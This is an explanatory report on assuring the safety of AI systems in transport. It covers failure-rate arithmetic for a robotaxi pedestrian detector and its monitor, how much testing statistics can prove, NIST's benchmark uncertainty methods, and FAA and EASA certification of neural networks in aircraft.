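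Designers can also limit the AI's responsibility so that its failures do less harm. They might use AI to perceive the road but leave steering and braking to conventional software, or rely on a human or a separate safety system to step in. Yu and colleagues concede that limiting the AI's role is often infeasible when the system is meant to act on its own.

At component level, engineers can improve the AI's performance across a wider range of scenes, or add a check on its output. Suppose they add a monitor to the robotaxi on city streets that catches 99% of the detector's misses and brakes in time. If the monitor's failures are independent of the detector's, the rate of dangerous misses, which neither of them catches, is

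$$10 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times (1 - 0.99) = 0.00001 \text{ an hour}$$

This is one per 100,000 hours, a hundredfold improvement. Not every dangerous miss ends in a collision, because the pedestrian may stop or the car may pass behind them.

Yu and colleagues treat redundancy as reducing the severity of a component's failure, since a miss that the monitor catches does little harm. The calculation above instead treats the monitor as reducing the frequency of dangerous misses. Either description is fair, but an assessor who lowers both $P$ and $S$ for the same monitor may count its benefit twice.

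A sample table in Brat's slides rates the risk of a collision between an automated aircraft and a small private one, first without safeguards and then with a system that detects and avoids traffic or, if necessary, ends the flight. With the safeguards, the collision's likelihood drops from "probable" to a lower class, and its severity drops from "catastrophic" to "hazardous". Avoiding traffic makes a collision less likely but doesn't make it less severe, so a real assessment would have to justify the lower severity rating separately.

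A safeguard can also introduce risks. If the robotaxi's monitor brakes wrongly in one of every 1,000 encounters, it causes a needless stop every 100 hours, or about ten for each missed pedestrian it catches. Needless stops can cause rear-end crashes, so the monitor belongs on the hazard list too.

### When the detector and its monitor fail together

The hundredfold improvement depends on the detector and the monitor failing independently. In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Low sun could blind both if they rely on cameras, and shared training images could leave both with the same gaps.

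Suppose that a tenth of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the monitor, and that the monitor catches 99% of the rest. The rate of dangerous misses is then

$$0.001 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.000109 \text{ an hour}$$

The rate of dangerous misses is about 0.00011 an hour, or one in roughly 9,000 hours, which is eleven times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The monitor still reduces dangerous misses, but by a factor of about nine instead of a hundred.

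A better monitor of the same kind would hardly reduce the total. Raising its catch rate on the remaining misses from 99% to 99.9% lowers the total only from 0.000109 to 0.000101, because the shared failures contribute 0.0001. Halving the shared failures instead lowers the total to about 0.00006. The engineers would therefore do better to replace the monitor's camera with radar, or train it on different data, than to improve the existing design.

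An assessor should also ask how the manufacturer measured the 99%. If testers created misses by deleting pedestrians from the detector's output at random, few of those misses would have a cause that also affects the monitor. On the detector's real misses, the monitor in this example would catch only about 89%. But collecting even thirty real misses would take about 30,000 hours of driving.

Yu and colleagues recommend using several different types of safeguard. They illustrate this with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and the next slice covers most of them. A common-mode failure is a hole that runs through several slices. Researchers are still working on how to quantify such combinations. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) assesses the probability of road hazards, accounting for imperfections in both a vehicle's perception and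 its safety monitors.

### Assurance before and during use

The first white paper organises these safeguards by when they act. Design-time assurance covers every step from collecting data to running the finished model. Engineers check the data, then the trained network, then the network again after compiling it for the vehicle's computer. They repeat the check because compiling can change the network, for example by rounding its weights to save memory, and the compiled version may miss a pedestrian whom the original barely detected. The results then go into a safety case.

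Testing is not the only source of such evidence. Slides by NASA (2024) describe Prophecy, a method that extracts simple rules from a trained network. Each rule has the form

$$\forall x:\ \sigma(x) \Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

Here $F(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, $\sigma$ is a pattern of activity in its inner neurons, and $P$ is a property that the output should have (not the probability used above). In the robotaxi, a rule might be that the network reports a pedestrian whenever a certain pattern appears. If engineers can prove the rule, it holds for every image that produces the pattern, including images they never tested. It does not cover images that produce other patterns, and it cannot show that a pedestrian is really there.

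Operation-time assurance deals with situations that the design work could not settle. If fog makes a robotaxi's camera images unlike anything in the training data, a monitor could detect this and a safety guard could limit the speed. Brat describes FRET, a NASA tool that turns requirements written in restricted English into formal logic, which other tools can use to build such monitors.

Contingency management is the last resort for failures that neither the AI nor its assurance can handle. The vehicle reduces or stops its service to stay safe, for example by making an emergency stop or an unplanned landing. These responses also need a hazard analysis because they can create new dangers, such as a car stopping on a railway crossing.

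### Why the probability is hard to know

A conventional program does not wear out, and the same inputs in the same state will trigger a given fault every time. Engineers therefore treat software failures as design errors and often consider their rates impossible to quantify. Yu and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not necessarily extend to machine learning. A network's performance is statistical, so a failure rate is meaningful, and testers can estimate it by counting mistakes on new images.

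But the estimate holds only for the mixture of conditions in the test. If a share $w_k$ of encounters happens in condition $k$, where the detector misses a fraction $m_k$ of pedestrians, the overall miss rate is

$$P = \sum_k w_k m_k$$

Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000 in daylight and 1 in 200 at dusk. If 1% of encounters happen at dusk, it misses about 1 in 10,000 overall, as in the example above. On a winter route where 20% of encounters happen at dusk, the same detector misses about 1 in 1,000.

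An assessor can correct for a known condition such as dusk. Many AI hazards are harder to assess because they come from inputs that nobody considered in training, so the assessor knows neither how common those inputs are nor how often the system misses them. Some AI components must also act as safeguards in emergencies so rare that there is little data on how well they perform. Automation may also remove a person who used to prevent accidents, and Yu and colleagues list measuring that lost contribution as an open challenge. Retraining changes the network, so earlier estimates may no longer apply.

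These uncertainties matter less for ranking hazards than for deciding whether to accept a system. In the robotaxi example, with severity measured by expected harm, a missed pedestrian would still be the greater risk even if the estimate of $P$ were ten times too high. But the same error could easily change whether the vehicle meets a numerical limit. NASA's *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation* warns that without suitable assurance methods, engineers cannot effectively manage the risks of AI in safety-critical systems, and developing such systems becomes uneconomic.

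### What the department lacks

The government is poorly equipped to check a manufacturer's estimates. U.S. DOT's overview lists four obstacles: too little expertise and too few tools and staff to assess AI systems, limited access to proprietary techniques and data, no powerful and credible test environment or benchmarks, and missing guidance or regulatory requirements. In the robotaxi example, the manufacturer would hold the images, the miss rates at dusk and the record of when the detector and monitor failed together. An outside assessor without those data could repeat the multiplication but not check its inputs. If there were no agreed benchmark, two manufacturers could also both report a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 from tests of very different difficulty.

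U.S. DOT's *Highlights* describes a HASS COE study that used public reports to California's motor vehicle department to classify why automated driving systems disengaged, meaning they stopped driving or a person took over. Such reports can help identify causes for a hazard list, but they are a poor guide to how often systems miss pedestrians, because a miss that nobody notices may never be reported.

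Neither white paper is legally binding, and manufacturers gain no approval by following them. The overview presents its framework as open and flexible, with no regulatory requirements. It also states that no standards for AI assurance existed in April 2024, although the FAA was preparing its own roadmap for aircraft. Yu and colleagues call their paper a starting point and do not prescribe practices for any particular industry. U.S. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) does not bind manufacturers either, because it covers internal use by the department's staff.

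The workshop programme was also meant to produce an initial assurance framework, common terminology and plans for coordination. The overview outlines a framework with the types of assurance described above but no metrics or pass marks. In late November 2026, the centre's list of activities and publications included no finished framework, no third paper in the series and no AI assurance workshop after May 2024. HASS COE has published a separate paper on software safety, and it sponsored a chatbot for the department's employees that launched in 2025, according to U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence at U.S. Department of Transportation* (2026).

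Other offices have taken up related work, mainly for public agencies that buy or use AI. U.S. DOT's *Get AI-Ready*, a page from ITS JPO, describes plans for a testing framework with common acceptance criteria for state and local agencies, but in June 2026 it still listed the resources as coming "soon". In September, U.S. DOT's *Learn & Connect* listed guidance on AI assurance and risk management as in development. The same office held a webinar that month, U.S. DOT's *Demystifying AI Procurement* (2026), whose topics included validation and assurance. The Federal Highway Administration is setting up a centre to speed the adoption of AI in surface transport, and FHWA's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Center of Excellence (AI COE)* (2026) invites states, companies and universities to help write a five-year roadmap.

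## How much testing would show that a system is safe

An assessor can check whether a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 by testing it and counting its misses. Even if it misses none, the result may not prove much, because a bad detector can get through a short test by luck. The assessor can use a simple statistical calculation to work out how much the result proves. Modest requirements are fairly easy to verify this way, but the strictest ones are hard to verify.

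### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ trials without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

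The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of $3/n$ or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

| Requirement | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 test items | 300 items | Depends on the test |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour |
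| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for a single unit |

The road figures come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report that used the 2013 US traffic death rate as its benchmark. The last row uses the FAA's guide figure for catastrophic failures.

Three hundred test items without a miss support a claim of at most one miss in 100. At that rate, a robotaxi that meets 10 pedestrians an hour would miss one every ten hours on average. To support a claim of at most one miss in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 encounters without a miss.

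### Counting deaths on the road

As human driving gets safer, a driverless fleet has to drive further to show that it is no worse. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, a fleet would need to drive 272 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles, though a single quarter is a weak basis for a benchmark.

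The calculation so far assumes that nobody dies. If the tester allows up to $k$ deaths, the condition becomes

$$e^{-np}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{(np)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

| Deaths in the test | Value of $np$ | Miles needed at 1.10 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 705 million |

One death therefore adds nearly 160 million miles to the test. The tester also has to choose $k$ in advance. A company that plans for 272 million miles without a death, has one, and then continues to 431 million gets two chances to pass. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

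The test is also hard on good vehicles. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, so it would usually fail. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than people:

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the human death rate per mile and $\lambda_1$ is the fleet's. The two numbers in the numerator set the 95% confidence and the 80% chance. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars some 500 years. A fleet 5% safer would need 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates.

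### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Running many copies of a system at once shortens testing, but not enough to make it practical when failures must be extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and it would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

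Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system survives a further $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for a thousand more. To expect a billion failure-free hours with the same odds, the observer would need to have already seen a billion. Neither argument depends on how the system works internally, so both apply to a neural network as much as to the conventional software of 1993.

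Despite this, Littlewood and Strigini considered the one-in-a-billion figure meaningful. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure, which is reasonable when each aircraft has many critical systems. But the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in that time, which would provide a thirtieth of the evidence needed.

Using two sensors can reduce the testing needed, provided they fail independently. The freighter's single detector needs 3 million encounters without a miss to show a miss rate of one in a million. Two independent sensors would reach that rate together if each missed one obstacle in a thousand, which takes only 3,000 encounters without a miss per sensor to show. But showing by testing that both miss the same obstacle no more than once in a million encounters again takes 3 million encounters.

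Butler and Finelli made this argument about programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who took that absence as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, joint failures among 27 versions of one program were far more common than independence predicted.

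Butler and Finelli saw two unwelcome options. They could relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up proving by experiment that software meets it. Littlewood and Strigini added a third option, designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be so reliable. They cited British nuclear guidance of the time, which set one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate to assume for safety software. A tester could check that figure by running about 30,000 demands without a failure.

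### Koopman's argument and the replies to it

Philip Koopman relied on the same reasoning when he said at the May 2024 workshop that millions of miles of driving do not come close to proving a car safe. According to *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment*, he added that safety involves important considerations far beyond net statistical risk, such as who bears the risk.

Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, told San Francisco's transport authority that proof of safety would take more than 100 million miles, when each company had driven about 5 million in the city. The arithmetic supports his point about mileage. At the 2025 death rate, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 95% chance of covering 5 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still have a 58% chance. A record of 5 million miles without a death would therefore do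 little to distinguish the two.

Engineers and companies have several replies, each of which replaces some of the missing miles with an assumption.

The most direct way to accumulate enough miles is to build a larger fleet. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and Waymo (2026) put its pace that month at over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet covers 272 million miles in about 16 months, but it would need more than 50 years to cover the 11 billion miles that would show a 20% improvement in the death rate. This approach works only if all these miles count equally, although the software and the cities changed along the way, and if the national death rate is a fair benchmark for city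 taxis. The evidence also arrives only after the cars have carried passengers and driven among pedestrians, so it cannot support the first decision to let them operate.

Assessing a fleet's safety takes far fewer miles if less severe events are counted. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that seat belts and air bags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving. He therefore suggested counting crashes, for which about a million miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Thomas (2016) replied on the list that the cars must also meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Showing a 20% improvement is also feasible. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it takes 65 million miles for reported crashes and 161 million for reported injuries.

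This reply holds only if the ratio of minor crashes to deaths is about the same for machines as for people, and it might not be. A robotaxi could avoid thousands of parking scrapes and still have a rare fault that makes it drive at full speed into a stopped lorry. A dispute in New York shows how hard this is to check. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the city's ride-hail drivers but 1.5 times their rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. A single incident made up a third of the evidence for the higher rate, which implies three incidents in all. If so, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the drivers' rate. So small a count cannot show whether the ratio of minor to serious crashes differs between machines and people.

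Simulation allows far more testing than driving on real roads. A million simulators running side by side would log 3 billion hours in about four months, but they would measure the failure rate in the simulated world. That rate applies to the real world only if the simulator includes the events that cause real failures, at realistic frequencies. Popov lists the imperfection of simulators among the open challenges in assessing driverless cars. Simulation is good at finding faults, because a crash in a realistic scene is a warning however rare the scene is, but it is much weaker as proof that no faults remain.

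Prior evidence matters because developers review designs, test components and follow standards before a car reaches the road, so no assessor starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to the same mailing list, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues wrote that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the claims one could already make. The researcher still found that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on initial confidence.

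Littlewood and Strigini showed that confidence in a system after testing can depend heavily on what the tester believed beforehand. A tester who can run a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, must essentially believe that the system has that chance before the test begins. A development method's good track record gives little support for such a belief. If the method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next system also succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure.

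Formal proof avoids counting trials, because it can cover rare inputs that testers never reach. Littlewood and Strigini worried about mistakes in proofs, but expected better techniques to reduce them, and computers can now check each step. Their deeper objection, that a proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, still holds. An engineer can prove that a car brakes whenever its software registers a pedestrian, but not that the software registers every pedestrian, because nobody has a formal definition of how pedestrians look to a camera.

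For cars, counting less severe crashes across a large fleet is the most useful of these approaches, because it produces real data within months. Aircraft systems with a one-in-a-billion target have no equivalent method, so their assessors rely much more on prior evidence and proof.

### When the software changes

All the mileage figures above assume that the system does not change during the test, but developers of driverless cars update their software regularly. In the Center for Auto Safety's podcast *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman said that 300 million miles without a death would be enough only under unrealistic assumptions, because a company might have been lucky and might have made a change yesterday that left its cars far less safe than a human driver.

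Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives an update every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles for that version, about eleven times the human rate. An assessor who wants a tighter limit has to assume that some evidence from earlier versions still applies.

When conventional software is updated, reviewers can often trace which parts the update affects and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight, so reviewers cannot make the same argument. The developer can rerun old tests on the new network to catch known mistakes that return, but this will not reveal new weaknesses in situations those tests do not cover.

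Engineers have long tried to carry evidence from one version of a program to the next with reliability growth models. These models use the times between past failures to predict how reliable the program is after each repair, and they work for modest reliability targets. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. Its developers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

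Most such models also assume that every repair works. But a bad repair can do more harm than the fault it was meant to remove, and Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident that it hasn't was to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

### When the test does not resemble use

The rule of three also requires the trials to be a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Three hundred consecutive frames from one video are closer to a single trial than to 300. A sample from Phoenix may not represent Boston. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by IIHS, an insurance industry institute, found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco.

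Popov criticises the usual calculations for treating the accident rate as the same on every mile. Under that assumption, driving without an accident can only improve the estimate. If each driving condition instead has its own weighted rate, as in the earlier example of daylight and dusk, the estimate of a fleet's overall accident rate can get worse even when the fleet has no accidents. This happens when the drives show that a rare and poorly tested condition is more common than the developer thought.

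Tests of language models have a similar problem. Evaluators usually give a model a fixed set of questions, known as a benchmark, and report the share it answers correctly. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), which introduces the publication NIST AI 800-3, explains that evaluators may use this number to measure either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on those questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

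The two can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator asks $n$ questions $r$ times each. Let $V_w$ be the average variance between a model's repeated answers to the same question, and $V_b$ the variance in its success rate from one question to another. The squared standard errors are then roughly

$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{V_w}{nr} \qquad\qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{V_b}{n} + \frac{V_w}{nr}$$

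If a model always answers the same 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly and the other 40 wrongly, its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%. The 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions is about 74% to 86%. Asking new questions will narrow that interval, but repeating the same 200 will not. Similarly, if an image detector always gives the same answer for the same image and passes a test of 300 images, its failure rate on those images is zero. The 1% limit applies to the larger set from which the tester drew them.

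NIST illustrated its methods with data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The results on one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, showed that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An agency that chose the higher-scoring model might therefore get no better accuracy on its own questions. NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. The statistical model often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

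The same analysis can separate how much a model's results vary when a question is repeated from how much they vary between questions. On two sets of tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge, a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on repeated table problems than on repeated arguments, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore do better to add new table problems than to repeat the old ones.

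None of this helps if a model has already seen the questions in training. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that NIST started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data hidden from developers for this reason. Hidden questions must still resemble the work the model will do, because generalized accuracy extends a benchmark result only to similar questions. A benefits office that wants to know how often a model will misread a claim therefore needs a random sample of its own claims, including the badly scanned ones.

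## Getting AI approved for aircraft

No practical test can show that aircraft software fails less than once in a billion hours, so the FAA also examines how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. A neural network does not produce the usual evidence. By early December 2026, the industry had drafted but not published a standard for the missing evidence, and applicants still had to agree on their methods with the FAA for each project.

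A landing aid for airliners, which finds the runway with a camera and a neural network, shows where the difficulty lies.

### From a failure to an assurance level

The landing aid's maker first works out the worst effect a failure could have. Wrong guidance may be a minor failure if the pilot is landing by eye in clear weather and only glances at the display, but it could be catastrophic if the autopilot follows the network to touchdown at night. Two industry guides, ARP4754A and ARP4761, explain how to do this analysis. The result determines the software's design assurance level (DAL).

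| Worst effect of a failure | Level | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Every condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | Every statement |
| Minor | D | No set amount |
| No safety effect | E | No set amount |

DO-178C, a software standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level. The FAA accepts it as one way to comply with the regulations. Engineers must produce more evidence of careful development for software that could do more harm, but they do not calculate a failure rate for it.

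Much of that evidence concerns traceability. Engineers break each system requirement into high-level software requirements, then break those into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from.

The coverage rules in the table help find code that no requirement calls for. For example, a warning might have to sound when the aircraft is below 150 metres and its wheels are up. At level A, three tests are enough for this decision, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Testers write these tests from the requirements rather than from the code. If some code never runs during the tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

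### Where a trained network breaks the chain

At the top of the chain, the landing aid's maker can still write that the system must report the runway's position to within three metres, in daylight, from five kilometres away. At the bottom, reviewers can still trace the code that runs a network to the network's definition, because that code only multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order.

In the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements. The network's designer cannot derive its weights by reasoning from the higher-level requirement, or show that the weights together satisfy that requirement.

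Code coverage doesn't restore this link. A single test case can exercise 100% of a neural network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Engineers also normally list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects of each, but the FAA warns that they may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

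Traditional software assurance also has no requirements for training data or the learning process, according to slides the FAA (2024) prepared for an advisory committee. A reviewer could therefore follow DO-178C fully without looking at the images used to train the landing aid.

The break matters least at level D, where DO-178C requires neither code coverage nor tests against low-level requirements. An applicant mainly has to show that the software meets its high-level requirements, which is also possible with a neural network.

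Existing regulations require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, whatever technology it uses. The FAA expects them to be adequate for neural networks that do not change in service, so new regulations may not be needed. However, applicants lack an accepted way to show compliance.

### The FAA's roadmap

An advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the FAA write a roadmap for AI, and the agency released it in August 2024, according to slides by the FAA (2024). The roadmap's seven guiding principles are to work within existing aviation rules, focus on safety, avoid personifying AI, distinguish "learned" from "learning" AI, proceed incrementally, gain experience in lower-risk uses, and draw on industry standards.

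**Learned AI** does not change after training. The maker of the landing aid could record images from airline flights, retrain the network and issue an update, but each new version would have to go through safety assurance before use. **Learning AI** keeps changing while in use. If each aircraft adjusted its own network after every landing, a fleet of 500 would have 500 different networks, none of which the FAA had assessed. Assessors would have to show that the learning process itself could never produce a dangerous network. The FAA treats learning AI as a research problem, gives it lower priority, and suggests that it may need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

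The FAA wants companies to begin where failures do little harm, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones. It thinks level D may be appropriate for a small drone, even for a system that could cause loss of control. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for high-criticality learned AI might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

Starting with low-risk uses limits the damage from mistakes and gives FAA engineers practice. But that experience may not apply well to higher levels, because level D largely avoids the broken link that causes problems there. The FAA could learn a lot about training data from many successful level D projects and still have no way to approve a level A network.

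Under the FAA's rule against personifying AI, a system can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot or crew member. Accountability lies with the people who design and maintain it, not with the system. The agency also worries that pilots who think of a system as a colleague will expect it to fail as a person would. A tired copilot might line up late with the runway, while a neural network might classify a road as a runway with high confidence. The maker must explain this second kind of failure to pilots.

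### What could replace traceability

The roadmap's main candidate for a new kind of argument is a set of three "overarching properties" (intent, correctness and innocuity), which the FAA has been studying with NASA and industry.

Intent means that the specification captures what people want from the system. Correctness means that the system does what the specification requires under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything the system does beyond its specification causes no unacceptable harm. The landing aid's maker would argue that the aid has each property and support the arguments with evidence, much as in a safety case.

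The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. Flight tests can support correctness by showing that the network finds runways. Innocuity requires reason to believe that the network has not also learned to react to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the grass at the airports in its training images. A test at an airport with different grass might reveal that fault, but only if somebody thought to run it. The three properties therefore make the structure of the argument clearer but do not supply the evidence. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a NASA presentation to an FAA meeting, still treated what counts as sufficient evidence as an open question.

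The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a policy memo on AI in aircraft certification by the end of 2024, and to issue papers on particular uses in early 2026. In the first, it would tell applicants to disclose their use of AI early. On 28 September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. No final AI policy or second version of the roadmap seems to have appeared by early December, although the agency calls the roadmap a living document. The FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), a paper for an international meeting in Cairo in June, is about using AI to find risks in safety data and contains no new certification policy.

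### The first agreed method

Without a general policy, the FAA settles new questions in "issue papers", which record how a particular applicant will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The company's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at level D, which is why Collins chose it as a trial.

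Collins sent the FAA a white paper that described the network's design, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved the issue paper. The approval covers only the method of showing compliance, and certifying a product that contains the network would be a further step.

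The cruise function is also an easy case because the original algorithm gives a correct answer for every input, so engineers can measure the network's error on the ground at as many points as they like. For the landing aid, people can label images of runways, but no formula gives the right answer for an unlabelled image. Success with networks that approximate equations therefore leaves most of the problem with images unsolved. The FAA's roadmap sets out one scenario for studying such networks and others for image recognition and perception.

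### The unfinished industry standard

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main product will have two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. The two organisations' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft.

The first issue will cover aircraft and air traffic systems that use supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers and does not change afterwards. It will go no higher than level C, so a maker whose analysis puts the network at level A or B cannot use it. It will not cover security or human factors.

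The standard centres on the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. For the landing aid, this would include both the network and the program that crops and brightens each image, because a fault in either could shift the runway's reported position. Developers set requirements for the constituent's performance and data at system level, then meet development objectives that are stricter when the possible harm is greater. They still use conventional standards for the rest of the system.

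According to the slides, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This approach replaces part of the missing traceability with statistical evidence, and the level C ceiling keeps that evidence practical to collect. The FAA's guide figure for a major failure is one per 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 flight hours without such a failure would support that figure, and 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day would log those hours in 300 days. The result holds only if those flights resemble future use.

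The committee has taken longer to agree than it planned. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

### How Europe differs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance, while the FAA began with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards first" and the American one "applications first".

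EASA sorts AI into three levels by its relationship to people. Level 1 assists them, level 2 works with them, and level 3 covers advanced automation. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so an assistant can still be safety-critical if a pilot has no time to check its advice.

EASA's guidance centres on "learning assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the result performs well on new inputs. An applicant must document where the data came from and whether it suits the intended conditions, test the network on independent data, and put a numerical bound on how much worse it may do on new inputs than on its training data. The applicant must also show that moving the network to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a W-shaped process, which adds a second V, for data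 and training, to the traditional V in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests.

Although their methods differ, both agencies start with networks that are frozen after training. EASA's initial guidance excludes machine learning from items at levels A and B. Neither agency's approach would currently allow the landing aid to guide an airliner to touchdown by itself.

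The FAA and EASA differ more in how they describe AI. EASA calls level 2 "human–AI teaming" and the goal of its rules "trustworthiness". The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI and would not describe a landing aid as a teammate. EASA also includes ethics, which the FAA leaves out of its roadmap. A company that sells in both the United States and Europe can use much of the same technical evidence, but it may need to describe the pilot's role differently to each agency.

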